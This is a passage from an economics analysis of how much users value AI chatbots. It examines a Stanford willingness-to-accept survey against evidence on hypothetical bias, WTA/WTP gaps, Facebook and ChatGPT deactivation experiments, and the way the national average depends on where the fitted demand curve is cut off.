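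Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, extended the comparison to 131 studies after reviewing more than 500 articles. Penn and Hu found that the bias is smaller when people choose between options, and that three additions to a questionnaire also reduce it:

- Cheap talk is a short script, read before the question, that warns people about the tendency to overstate.
- Consequentiality means persuading respondents that their answers could affect what happens.
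- A certainty follow-up asks people how sure they are, so that researchers can discount the doubtful answers.

The AI survey asks for a choice but has none of the three additions. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, also concluded that hypothetical bias appears in some settings but not others.

Defenders of surveys cite a 1996 study by Carson and three co-authors, which gathered 616 comparisons between survey values and values inferred from behavior. On average, the survey value was 0.89 times the behavioral one. Taken at face value, this means people slightly understate their values in surveys.

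The studies disagree partly because they used different benchmarks. Murphy and colleagues compared survey answers with cash that people handed over. Carson and his co-authors compared them with estimates based on behavior, such as visitors' travel costs. Those estimates depend on the researcher's assumptions, including what an hour of a visitor's driving time is worth. The survey answers and the behavioral estimates could both be too high and still give a ratio of 0.89.

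The goods also differ. The 1996 comparison covered things that people use, such as places for outdoor recreation, because researchers can measure behavior only for those goods. People use chatbots too, which favors the defenders.

### When an answer has consequences

In 2007, Carson and the economist Theodore Groves offered a deeper explanation, arguing that a survey answer counts as real economic behavior if the respondent thinks it might influence a decision. Someone who believes the government may read the results has the same reason to answer carefully as someone voting in a referendum. In their theory, two further conditions make the truth the best answer to a yes/no question. The government must be able to make people pay if the plan goes ahead, and the answer must not change what people are offered later.

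A question about donations doesn't measure value accurately, because payment is voluntary. If a charity asks whether you would give $20 to protect a forest, you can say yes without paying, which may encourage it to launch the campaign, and then leave the giving to others. Hypothetical donations therefore overstate the forest's value to people and real donations understate it, so the ratio between them exaggerates the bias in the survey answers.

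A survey question about a new product doesn't give people a reason to answer truthfully, because their answers affect what is offered later. If a company asks whether you would buy a better chatbot for $20, saying yes makes the company more likely to build one, and you can still decide later not to buy it. You therefore have a reason to say yes even if you wouldn't pay $20. If you already want the product and suspect that the company is using the answers to set a price, you have a reason to say no.

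When respondents are sure that their answers won't affect anything, the theory makes no prediction, because every answer leaves them equally well off. They may tell the truth out of courtesy or say whatever comes to mind.

The AI question is close to this last case. It concerned a private good, mentioned no policy that the results might inform, and carried no chance of payment. Some respondents may still have imagined consequences. Those who thought the offer was real might have accepted any sum and planned to keep using AI in secret, which would lower the estimate. Those who thought the survey might lead to restrictions might have refused every offer so that the tools would stay available, which would raise it. Theory can't show which effect is larger.

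### Selling instead of buying

Almost all of this evidence concerns WTP, but the AI survey measures willingness to accept (WTA), and there is no reason to assume that WTA is biased in the same direction. People who say they would pay $50 for something may overstate their WTP because they forget what else they could do with the money. People who say they would give something up for $50 may understate their WTA because they forget how much trouble it would be to go without it.

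*The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (Penn and Hu, 2021) found little support for the fear of exaggerated answers that has led many economists, like the NOAA panel, to avoid WTA questions. Penn and Hu collected 86 results from 21 studies that measured WTA both hypothetically and with real money. One study seemed to account for much of the method's bad reputation. Most of the others showed no bias, or less than studies of WTP usually found. Penn and Hu then ran a field experiment with containers of honey and found no significant difference between hypothetical and real WTA.

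Liu and Tian (2021), in *Downward Hypothetical Bias in the Willingness to Accept Measure for Private Goods*, found a bias opposite to the one the panel feared. In a field experiment on livestock trading in China, they asked people to state the least they would accept. For one group the question was purely hypothetical. For the others there was a 25%, 75% or 100% chance that the researchers would carry out the trade. The hypothetical group named sums about 12% lower than the group whose trades were certain, and the sums rose with the chance of a real trade.

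The table adjusts the national estimate of $172 billion a year by each ratio, assuming every AI user's answer is wrong by the same proportion.

| Evidence | Measure | Stated value divided by real value | Corrected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional belief about overstatement | WTP | 2 to 3 | $57 billion to $86 billion |
| Murphy and colleagues, median | WTP | 1.35 | $128 billion |
| Penn and Hu, honey | WTA | no significant difference | $172 billion |
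| Carson and co-authors, surveys against behavior | Mostly WTP | 0.89 | $194 billion |
| Liu and Tian, livestock | WTA | 0.88 | $196 billion |

The two rows on WTA are more relevant to AI because they match the type of question, but each comes from a single experiment on physical goods that people routinely sell. According to *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012), the bias is much easier to predict when researchers account for how familiar the task is to respondents. Selling access to a chatbot is an unfamiliar task, which is a reason for caution about the AI survey.

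### Paying people to leave Facebook

Some of the researchers behind the AI survey had earlier asked the same kind of yes/no question with real money at stake. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, recruited representative samples of American Facebook users through a market research firm in the summers of 2016 and 2017. They offered each person a single sum between $1 and $1,000 to give up Facebook for a month, and said they would pick one in every 200 respondents at random and carry out that person's choice. Those picked who had accepted the money received it at the end of the month, after the researchers had checked that they had stayed off the site.

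The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, $32 to $72 and $27 to $52, so the apparent fall may be due to chance. Respondents who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there asked for more, and those who also used Instagram or YouTube asked for less. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure produced values that were not statistically different from those produced by the yes/no question.

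In a laboratory experiment with European students, the median monthly values were €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps, €536 for WhatsApp and zero for Twitter. Most of these values were large even though payment again depended on giving up the service. In interviews afterwards, students said they relied on WhatsApp to coordinate with family, friends and classmates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2019 paper also reports much larger hypothetical surveys, with 64,940 responses, but these asked about giving up whole categories of service for a year. The main article therefore has no hypothetical figure for a month without Facebook to compare with the real one. The closest is the 2017 hypothetical median for all social media, which was $322 a year. The real monthly figure for Facebook alone comes to $453 over twelve months. If hypothetical questions inflated WTA two or three times, one would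 expect the hypothetical figure for all social media to be higher than the real figure for Facebook, but it was lower.

This comparison is weak evidence, because the large surveys sampled internet users in general, including people who hardly use social media, and people may not value a year at twelve times what they value a month. It still makes a threefold exaggeration harder to believe.

The Facebook experiments are also relevant to the criticism that people ignore the size of what they are giving up. The medians for two weeks and a month were 2.7 and 4.5 times the median for one week. If they had been proportional to duration, they would have been 2 and about 4.3 times as high. Facebook users paid attention to duration, although this doesn't show that AI users do.

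A one-in-200 chance may be too small to make a choice feel real, since it reduces a $50 offer to an expected payment of 25 cents. In Carson and Groves's theory, any chance of consequences is enough, but Liu and Tian found that people named higher sums as the chance increased. If Facebook users behaved like the livestock traders, even the "real" medians were somewhat too low.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

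The closest anyone has come to testing the AI question with real payments is an experiment designed for another purpose. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants between May and July 2026. They recruited through Prolific, which also supplied respondents for the valuation surveys. Participants had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, have used it for at least a month, browse mainly with Chrome, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

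The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI for two weeks and 319 to go without it for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. It also checked each participant's ChatGPT history, which includes conversations on other devices, so a message sent from a phone would count as a violation. People in the two-week group received $80 only if they complied, and those in the one-day group received $5.71. Everyone could also earn $22.25 for answering surveys.

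Most people did what they had agreed to do. In the two-week group, 263 people (86%) completed the final survey, and 214 of those (81%) had avoided AI throughout. In the one-day group, 237 (74%) completed it, and 217 of those (92%) had avoided AI. So 70% of the people assigned to two weeks both completed the survey and avoided AI.

Some of the other 30% probably accepted $40 a week and then discovered that AI was worth more to them. The 49 people who finished the study but used AI anyway gave up $80 or risked losing it. For them, accepting $40 a week understated the value of AI, the same direction of error that Liu and Tian found. But the dropout rate was higher in the group that gave up AI for only a day, so boredom with the daily surveys may explain most of the dropouts. A single careless message also counted as a violation, while someone who used a different assistant on their phone and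 didn't admit it would have been counted as compliant.

The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help instead of ChatGPT. There was no significant effect on emotional state, broader well-being or hours worked.

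If users didn't expect to be less lonely, they may have asked for more money than they needed to make up for two weeks without AI. The drop in loneliness is small, though, and is self-reported by people who knew which group they were in. Even with equal working hours, people may get less done without AI. The paper doesn't report valuations from both before and after the experiment, so it can't show whether people valued AI less after going without it, as users did with Facebook in the 2020 deactivation study.

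The follow-up survey gives reason to be cautious about self-reports. Two weeks after the experiment, people in the two-week group said they were using AI much less than people in the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no significant difference between the groups in messages, sessions or time spent.

### Why the recruitment figures give no price

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and report that 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. These figures don't give a reliable real-world acceptance rate to check the Stanford survey against, mainly because it is unclear how many people answered the $40 question. The rate is 37% if all 7,900 answered it, but higher if only people who met the earlier requirements did, which is possible because the question comes last in the list of requirements. Zhao and colleagues also report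 that 1,250 of the people screened met the criteria and received an invitation, which does not fit easily with either reading.

The demand curve from the March 2026 survey predicts that 75% of users would accept $40 a week, or about $173 a month. If about 3,900 people answered the $40 question, the acceptance rate matches the curve. If all 7,900 did, users refused far more often than the curve predicts, and the survey would seem to undervalue AI. The published counts are consistent with either conclusion.

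Zhao and colleagues could clear up the denominator by publishing how many people saw the $40 question and how many of each type said yes, but other problems would remain. Saying yes also let people into a study that paid for surveys, so some may have said yes without meaning to finish. Others may have said no because they did not want to answer surveys every day. A single price also gives only one point on a demand curve.

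### Bids for help from AI

People have bid for AI itself in a few experiments. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing that a correct diagram would earn them $0.50. They bid through the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure and paid out of a fixed sum they had been given.

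Average bids fell as the tool got worse, from $0.27 after one mistake to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool had kept the same success rate, expected winnings per attempt would have been about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, so the expected value fell by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool. The effort made each attempt worth less to them, and some may have doubted their own skill. Still, the result suggests that using real money makes people's valuations more serious but not precise. It also can't show what AI is worth in daily life, because the researchers chose the $0.50 prize.

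*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people in 52 countries to bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each of four chatbots they had just talked to. The researchers explained the same bidding procedure and tested whether people understood it, but the bids were hypothetical. Without a real price draw, the procedure gives people no more reason to answer honestly than an ordinary question does. People bid $0.43 a week more for a model trained on their own past ratings than for the standard version.

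Those bids agreed well with people's other answers. The chatbot with the highest bid was also the highest rated 72% of the time. Answers agreed much less with behavior. The chatbot people spoke to first or wrote to most was their stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick among four. This does not prove that the stated preferences were wrong, since whom people speak to first is a poor measure of value. It does show that survey answers agree with each other much more readily than with actions.

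### Subscriptions and browsing

About a quarter of the users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had a paid subscription, but on the March 2026 demand curve, 44% of users would refuse $20, a common monthly subscription price, to go without AI for a month. These figures are compatible because the free versions are good enough for many people. A person can value having AI at $60 a month and value the paid version at only $5 more than the free one. Subscription decisions therefore reflect the value of the upgrade, which can be much smaller than the loss from a rule that removed both versions.

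Paid access raised the median WTA by only $2.90, but this is not evidence of careless answers either, because subscribers who give up AI also save the fee. Someone who pays $20 and asks for $2.90 more than a similar free user values AI at about $23 more before subtracting the fee, unless an employer covers the cost.

People also give up time to use free tools, and browsing records show where that time goes. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) tracks browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers instead measured how much of each household's online time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to websites whose functions a chatbot could take over. Households with a larger share were more likely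 to adopt ChatGPT later, and the researchers used that difference to estimate the effects of adopting it.

Adopting ChatGPT greatly increased the time households spent on leisure websites but did not change the time they spent on productive tasks, such as job searches and education. People mostly used ChatGPT during productive tasks, and Blank and colleagues infer that it let households finish those tasks faster. Households normally spend some of any extra time online on productive tasks, so if that time stays flat while leisure grows, the tasks must have become quicker. Using their model, Blank and colleagues estimate an efficiency gain of 76% to 176%.

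This behavior is evidence that users benefit, and it doesn't rely on their answers to a question about money. Converting the benefit into dollars takes further assumptions. If a household spends ten hours a month on productive online tasks and ChatGPT doubles its efficiency, it would need ten more hours to do the same work without ChatGPT. Those hours would be worth $124.50, the survey's average, if the household valued its time at $12.45 an hour. That is a plausible figure for many Americans, but the calculation overstates the benefit because a household that lost ChatGPT would drop some of the less important tasks instead of spending ten more hours on them.

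The efficiency estimate also depends on a fair comparison between households. The estimated rise in leisure browsing, 150 log points, is an increase to about four and a half times the original level, a very large effect for one website. Households that in 2021 used the kinds of sites chatbots now replace may have changed their habits for other reasons, such as returning to the office after the pandemic, though the researchers compared households of similar types in the same region. The data also exclude phones, work and everything offline, and end before the release of the models that people valued in 2026.

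### Asking the Stanford question with real money

None of these studies replaces a direct test, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list validation against revealed preferences as future work. The test would use their existing question. They would recruit two groups in the same way, offer both the same seven sums to go without AI for a month, and tell only one group that the researchers will carry out the choices of some people picked at random. Everything else, including the wording, should be identical, so that any difference between the groups comes from the chance that their choices will be carried out.

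A real-money test would not cost much. If people answer as they did in March 2026, a randomly drawn offer would cost about $98 on average, counting refusals as zero. With 2,000 people in the real-money group and a one-in-200 chance of selection, the researchers would expect to select ten people and pay out about $1,000 in total. The sample size is not an obstacle, since Aral and colleagues have already offered choices with real stakes to 19,923 users of four social networks.

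A second real-money group, with a chance of one in 20, would show whether one in 200 is enough. If the two groups gave the same answers, as Carson and Groves would predict, later surveys could use the cheaper one-in-200 version. If people asked for more when the chance was higher, as the livestock traders did, the cheaper version would understate the value of AI. Payments to this group would total about $10,000.

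Two groups of 2,000 people are enough to detect a large bias. If hypothetical answers exceed real ones by 35%, the average in the real-money group would be about $92 instead of $124.50, and chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. If hypothetical answers are 12% too low, the real-money average would be about $141. That $17 gap is roughly the margin of error for a comparison of this size, so the researchers would need about 4,000 people in each group to detect it reliably.

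The hard part is enforcement, because Facebook is one site but AI is now part of search engines, phones and office software. The researchers would have to list which tools count before anyone answers, and give both groups the same list. They could check chat histories and block the listed tools with an extension like the one Zhao and colleagues used, but they would need a version of it for phones. They should also ask beforehand whether respondents' employers require them to use AI.

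People who expect to cheat successfully will accept small sums to give up AI, which makes AI look less valuable than it is. The researchers could estimate the size of this problem by telling a random half of the real-money group how they will check for cheating. If that half demands more money, some people in the other half were planning to cheat.

If participants had a one-in-20 chance of being picked, about 60 would accept the money and go without AI for a month. The researchers could then ask these people the question again, along with a similar number who had accepted but were not picked. The groups would be too small to measure a modest change, but comparing them could reveal a large one, such as people wanting half as much money to give up AI for a second month.

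## Being paid to give AI up versus paying to keep it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much users would have to be paid to give up AI tools, their willingness to accept (WTA), because users already have the tools. They could have asked how much users would pay to keep them, and in experiments with other goods, answers to that question are usually less than half as large as WTA. Whether their reason justifies using WTA depends on why the two answers differ and on how a rule would affect users.

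### When the two answers should agree

In standard economic theory, willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) differ only because paying makes people poorer and compensation makes them richer. Robert Willig showed in 1976 that this income effect is very small when the price of a good changes. Carson explains that in that case the size of the gap depends on income elasticity, or how strongly demand for the good responds to income.

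Suppose the accountant buys 100 document checks a month from an AI service at 20 cents each. The price rises to 30 cents, and she cuts back to 80 checks. She loses about 10 cents on each of 90 checks, the average of the two quantities, or $9. Willig's approximation for the gap is

WTA − WTP ≈ η × A² / M,

where η is the income elasticity, A is the lost surplus and M is income. If she earns $4,000 a month and her demand rises in proportion to her income, η is 1 and the gap is 81 / 4,000, or 2 cents. She would pay about $8.99 to prevent the price rise and accept about $9.01 to put up with it.

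Michael Hanemann, one of the designers of the Alaska survey, showed in 1991 that the gap can be much wider when people lose a good outright and cannot choose how much of it to buy. It then also depends on how easily they can replace the good. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, use a formula from the economist Robert Sugden that makes the reason easier to see. Someone who has received their WTA and lost the good would pay exactly that sum to get it back, because they would end up where they started. Their WTA is therefore what they would be willing to pay if they were richer by that amount. If k is the part of each extra dollar of income that they would add to their WTP, then

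WTA ≈ WTP + k × WTA, so WTA / WTP ≈ 1 / (1 − k).

A man who has lost his voice might speak through an AI tool that nothing else can replace. He lives on $2,000 a month and would pay up to $1,000 of it to keep the tool, because he needs the rest for food and rent. If his income rose, he would be willing to put 80 cents of every extra dollar toward the tool, so his k is 0.8 and his WTA is $1,000 / (1 − 0.8), or $5,000 a month. His WTA is higher because his income limits what he can pay but not what he can ask for. If another company sold an equally good tool for $60 a month, he would pay no more than $60 a month to keep the first one and would accept $60 a month to give it up.

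Most chatbot users are much more like the accountant than like this man. Suppose someone has an income of $6,000 a month and the survey's average WTA of $124.50. If their WTP rises in proportion to their income, k is about 0.02, and they would pay about $122 to keep AI. So according to the standard theory, it hardly matters which question the researchers asked. Using WTP instead of WTA would lower the national total only from $172 billion to $169 billion.

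### The mug experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, found a wide gap between selling and buying prices for goods that cost only a few dollars. In one experiment, they gave a coffee mug, sold for $6 at the campus bookstore, to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. Owners then marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy. Seating was unrelated to how much students liked mugs, so about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Over four rounds, the students made four, one, two and two trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

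The students understood the procedure. Before trading mugs, they had traded tokens that the researchers would exchange for known sums of cash, and they made almost exactly the number of trades that theory predicts.

Another experiment, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada, added a third group. These "choosers" had no mug and decided, for each of a series of sums, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. The median value was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Sellers and choosers faced the same choice, since both would end up with either a mug or cash, but sellers asked for more than twice as much because they thought of the mug as theirs. This tendency to ask more to give up something one owns than one would pay to get it is called the endowment effect.

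It also appears when no money is involved. Knetsch gave one class mugs and offered to swap them for chocolate bars, and 89% kept the mug. In a class that started with chocolate, only 10% swapped it for a mug. When a third class could choose either, 56% took the mug.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the effect by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If a mug is worth G dollars to someone as a gain, and they weigh losses λ times as heavily, they will ask for λG to sell it. The medians for sellers and choosers imply that λ is about 7.12 / 3.12, or 2.3. If people also felt the money they spent as a loss, buyers would have offered much less than choosers were willing to forgo. They offered only 25 cents less, although the difference grew to $1.50 in a repeat with price tags on the mugs.

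Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap comes from how researchers run these experiments. They first repeated the mug experiment and found the usual gap. After they trained participants in the bidding procedure, gave them paid practice rounds and kept their decisions anonymous, owners no longer valued the mugs more than buyers did. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden replied in 2011 that a gap remained for lottery tickets even with these procedures.

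The AI survey gave respondents no training or practice rounds. Under those conditions, people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, whether that gap reflects a real preference or unfamiliar procedures.

### How large the gap usually is

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell 1999; journal version 2002) covers 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. Across 201 experiments, the ratio of average WTA to average WTP had a mean of 7.17, which a few very high ratios pull up, and a median of 2.60. The ratio tended to be higher for goods less like those people buy in shops, and was highest for health, safety and public goods. It was no lower in experiments that used real money, and it was lower among students than among the general public.

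The pattern across goods fits Hanemann's theory, because clean air is harder to replace than chocolate, but the ratios are much too high for the theory to explain. By Sugden's formula, a ratio of 3 for mugs implies that someone who won $100 would be willing to spend $67 of it on mugs. The average ratio implies that people would spend 86 cents of every extra dollar on whatever good the researchers chose. Horowitz and McConnell also calculated the income elasticities of WTP that the ratios imply. The lowest was 80, while the highest they found in other research was about 1. Carson thinks the gap is unsurprising, since theory predicts it for public goods and psychology predicts it for losses in general. He is right that a gap should exist, but a lack of substitutes does not explain the gap for mugs.

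Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, repeated the review with newer studies and found an average ratio of 3.28. They confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods and that hypothetical questions are not the only cause. Horowitz and McConnell had found larger gaps with incentive-compatible methods, but Tunçel and Hammitt found smaller ones. The gap was also smaller when people had experience valuing the good, in real markets or through repeated trials.

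The ratio for AI may differ from these averages, but they give a rough idea of how much the estimate could change. The table divides the national estimate of $172 billion by each ratio.

| Source of the ratio | WTA / WTP | National total using WTP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard theory, for the typical user above | 1.02 | $169 billion |
| Kahneman and colleagues, sellers and buyers of mugs | 2.5 | $69 billion |
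| Horowitz and McConnell, median | 2.60 | $66 billion |
| Tunçel and Hammitt, average | 3.28 | $53 billion |
| Horowitz and McConnell, average | 7.17 | $24 billion |

Dividing by a ratio might give a reasonable total, but it would not show what any particular user would pay. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked 4,000 American adults both to buy and to sell lottery tickets for real money. WTA was higher than WTP, as usual, but the two were almost uncorrelated. People who asked a lot for a ticket did not offer more for one, and in some analyses they offered slightly less. Smaller studies have found weak positive correlations.

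If the same is true of AI, the survey's findings about who values it most may depend on which question people are asked. Regular users asked for more money than infrequent users to give AI up, but they might not be willing to pay more to keep it. An agency could therefore reach different conclusions about which groups a rule would hurt, depending on which question it relied on.

Chapman and colleagues also found little sign that people with a wider gap were more averse to losses in gambles, though the usual explanation predicts they would be. Other researchers have found such a link, one group with a physical object in Germany and another with students, so loss aversion may still explain part of the gap. A theory that fits the American results better is that people are cautious because they are unsure what a good is worth. Someone who thinks a month of AI is worth between $10 and $60 to them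 will not sell it for less than $60 or pay more than $10 for it. Their honest WTA is then $60, the top of the range of what they think they might lose. The theory would also explain why experience narrows the gap, since people who have valued a good before should be surer of its worth.

### A dollar to keep Facebook, $59 to leave it

Cass Sunstein's *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026) reports an especially large gap for social media, which like most chatbot use is free. In April 2018, Sunstein surveyed 439 Facebook users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. He asked some of them the most they would pay each month to use Facebook and others the least they would accept to stop. The median answers were $1 to use it and $59 to stop, and 46% of those asked about paying said they would pay nothing.

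A larger, nationally representative survey covered nine platforms. The median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site and wanted $99 to stop. The averages were closer together, at $17.58 and $95.54, because some users would pay a lot.

Sunstein offers several explanations for the low WTP figures. Some people may use social media out of habit but consider it a waste of time and not worth paying for. Others may have answered zero in protest. Because Facebook had always been free, zero could mean "if you start charging me, I'm leaving" and be a poor measure of the site's value. Asking people what they would pay also reminds them of what else they could do with the money, while asking what payment they would accept may not.

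*Valuing Facebook* (2019), the original article on the surveys, concedes that the WTA figures may also reflect protest, and its results give some support for this. The median WTA was between $88 and $100 for all nine platforms, from WhatsApp to Pinterest. In the real-money laboratory experiment with European students, the medians ranged from zero for Twitter to €536 for WhatsApp. The two groups were very different, but Sunstein's respondents seem to have thought that about $100 was a fair price for giving up almost any platform.

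For Facebook, the WTA figure is the higher of the two and the better supported, because experiments have measured it with real payments. The median was $100 a month in Allcott and colleagues' deactivation study, and $38 and $48 in the Stanford group's experiments. People who turn down real money in protest lose that money, so protest alone can't explain these values.

The protest against paying may be weaker for AI. Companies have sold chatbot subscriptions for years, and a quarter of the people in the March 2026 survey had one, so a monthly price would not outrage them. Someone on the free version might still resent a fee for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure the gap by asking a random half of their next sample whether they would pay a given sum to keep using AI tools if free access ended tomorrow for a month. Both groups should see the same seven sums, and the researchers should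 ask people who refuse to pay whether they object to the price or to being charged at all.

### Three kinds of rule

The Stanford group's reasoning is sound for a rule that withdraws a tool people already use, because users would lose something they have. Carson regards WTA as the theoretically correct measure of harm. The NOAA panel agreed, although it distrusted survey answers to WTA questions.

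Analysts still have to decide whether to count the part of WTA that comes from loss aversion. Kahneman and colleagues regard the endowment effect as a genuine feature of people's preferences, which would mean counting it. But if the pain of parting with a tool fades after a few weeks, the analyst should count it as a one-time loss. The gap between WTA and willingness to pay should be small if the rule removes one chatbot and leaves close rivals available. Kahneman and colleagues expect owners to sell without reluctance when they can easily buy a perfect substitute for less than the price offered.

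A rule that delays a new model is different, because nobody has the model yet. People would forgo a gain, and the mug experiments suggest that they value a future gain much as buyers do. In informal trials, Kahneman and colleagues also saw weaker endowment effects when people received only the right to a good at a later date. Using WTA figures from current users would therefore overstate the cost of a delay, by a factor of 2.3 if the ratio for AI were the same as for mugs.

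The best question for valuing a delay is probably the one the choosers answered: would you rather have the new model next month, or this sum of money? It doesn't ask people to give up anything they own, and it avoids the resentment of being asked to pay. Researchers could check the answers against what subscribers pay for better models.

However, people may already be counting on the new model. In Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's version of loss aversion theory, people judge what they get against what they expected to get. If a company has announced a release date and customers have planned around it, a last-minute delay may feel like a loss. A regulator could prevent much of this loss by announcing its testing period before companies announce release dates.

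The choice matters least for rules that only add friction, such as an age check. These work like a small price rise, so Willig's result applies. If the check takes five minutes and a user values her time at $20 an hour, it costs her $1.67. She would pay about that much to avoid the check and accept about that much to go through it. Someone who stops using the chatbot to avoid the check usually loses less than $1.67, because otherwise she would have spent the five minutes. The exceptions are people who leave out of impatience and regret it.

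But an age check that requires a passport or a face scan takes some of the user's privacy as well as their time. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 to allow access to it. An agency could therefore make the same age check look cheap or very expensive, depending on which question it used. Some people, such as adults without identity documents, may be unable to pass the check at all. They lose the tool, so the agency should count their loss as it would if the tool were withdrawn.

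### Possession or legal right

Some economists would object that the choice of measure should depend on what people have a right to, not on what they currently have. Horowitz and McConnell use farmland to illustrate how much the assignment of rights can matter. If people demand seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, roughly seven times as much land would stay undeveloped when developers have to buy the public's consent as when the public has to buy the development rights from landowners.

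On this view, the right measure for AI depends on whether users have a right to the tool or other people have a right to be safe from it. Users of a free chatbot don't own it, and the company can usually change or close the service when it likes. If the public is entitled to protection from a dangerous tool, the relevant figure is users' WTP, because the tool's users should have to show that they would pay enough to make the danger acceptable to everyone else.

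The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about a rule. Suppose a group of users would want $80 to give up a tool but would pay only $20 to keep it. Their neighbors, whom the tool puts at risk, would pay $50 to be rid of it and would want at least $50 to live with it. The neighbors' $50 isn't enough to compensate the users for losing the tool, so the tool should stay, but the users' $20 isn't enough to compensate the neighbors for the risk, so it should go. Hammitt (2015), in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*, points out that this conflict between the two halves of the compensation test is an old problem, which a large gap between WTA and WTP makes more likely. He adds that the same people often receive the benefits and bear the costs. Researchers can then ask them a single question about the whole rule, including both the tool they would lose and the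 risk they would avoid.

A strong argument for choosing between WTP and WTA by legal rights rather than possession is that a possession test rewards companies for releasing products early. Suppose a developer has a risky model and expects a regulator to block it. If analysts use WTP before release and WTA afterwards, the developer can double or triple the measured cost of the rule by giving the model to millions of people a week before the regulator decides, even though this makes the model neither more useful nor less dangerous.

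The law does not always show which measure to use, but it helps in some cases. If a chatbot breaks an existing law, for example by exposing people's medical records, its users were never entitled to that version of it, and the agency should ask what they would pay for it. If a new rule takes away a tool that was lawful when people began to rely on it, they have a better claim to compensation, and WTA is the right measure. If a tool was released while a regulator was openly considering whether to allow it, users' claim is weak, and using WTA would reward the developer for not waiting for the decision.

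## Why the average is ten times the median

Whether researchers ask what people would pay for AI or what they would accept to give it up, they have to turn yes/no answers into one national figure. In March 2026, users wanted an average of $124.50 to go without AI for a month, but the median was $11.48. The national total of $172 billion a year is the number of users times the average. Using the median instead gives about $16 billion.

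When Corrigan and colleagues ran their Facebook auctions with real money, the average online bidder wanted $1,921 to leave the site for a year and the median bidder wanted $100. A wide gap therefore doesn't prove that the survey went wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the gap for AI suggests that a small number of users get outsized value from it, which is probably part of the explanation. But the average also depends heavily on the $500 limit at which the researchers stop counting, and on the answers of a few dozen people.

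### A curve with no average

If m is the median, the researchers' logit model can be rewritten to give the share of users who refuse an offer of p dollars:

share refusing p = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^b),

where b is the β of the original formula. When p equals m, the share is one half, as it should be. The number b controls how quickly people give in as the offer rises. If b is large, nearly everyone's value is close to the median. If it is small, values vary so widely that many people accept $1 while many others refuse $500.

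Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report b, but it can be calculated from their other figures. With a median of $11.48, the area under the curve between $0 and $500 is $124.50 only if b is about 0.41. They also estimate that raising the logarithm of the offer by one makes people 8.4 to 8.7 percentage points more likely to accept, which is consistent with the 8.5 points that a b of 0.41 implies across their seven offers.

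A b this small has an awkward consequence. For large offers, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the share refusing is close to (m/p)^b. The area under that curve up to a limit C is roughly

m^b × C^(1 − b) / (1 − b).

If b is 1 or less, the area grows without limit as C rises, though more slowly when b is exactly 1. If b is above 1, the curve has a finite average of m × (π/b) / sin(π/b). With the same median and a b of 2, for example, the average would be $18.

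So the fitted curve has no average, and the researchers get $124.50 only because they stop the calculation at $500. The table shows the results for other stopping points as well. Only the average and total at $500 are the researchers' own. The other figures were recalculated from their published median and average, and the rows above $500 assume that the curve continues beyond the largest amount respondents were shown.

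| Highest sum counted | Share of users who would refuse it | Average per month | National total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 22% | $76 | $105 billion |
| $500 | 18% | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | 14% | $201 | $279 billion |
| $2,000 | 11% | $322 | $445 billion |

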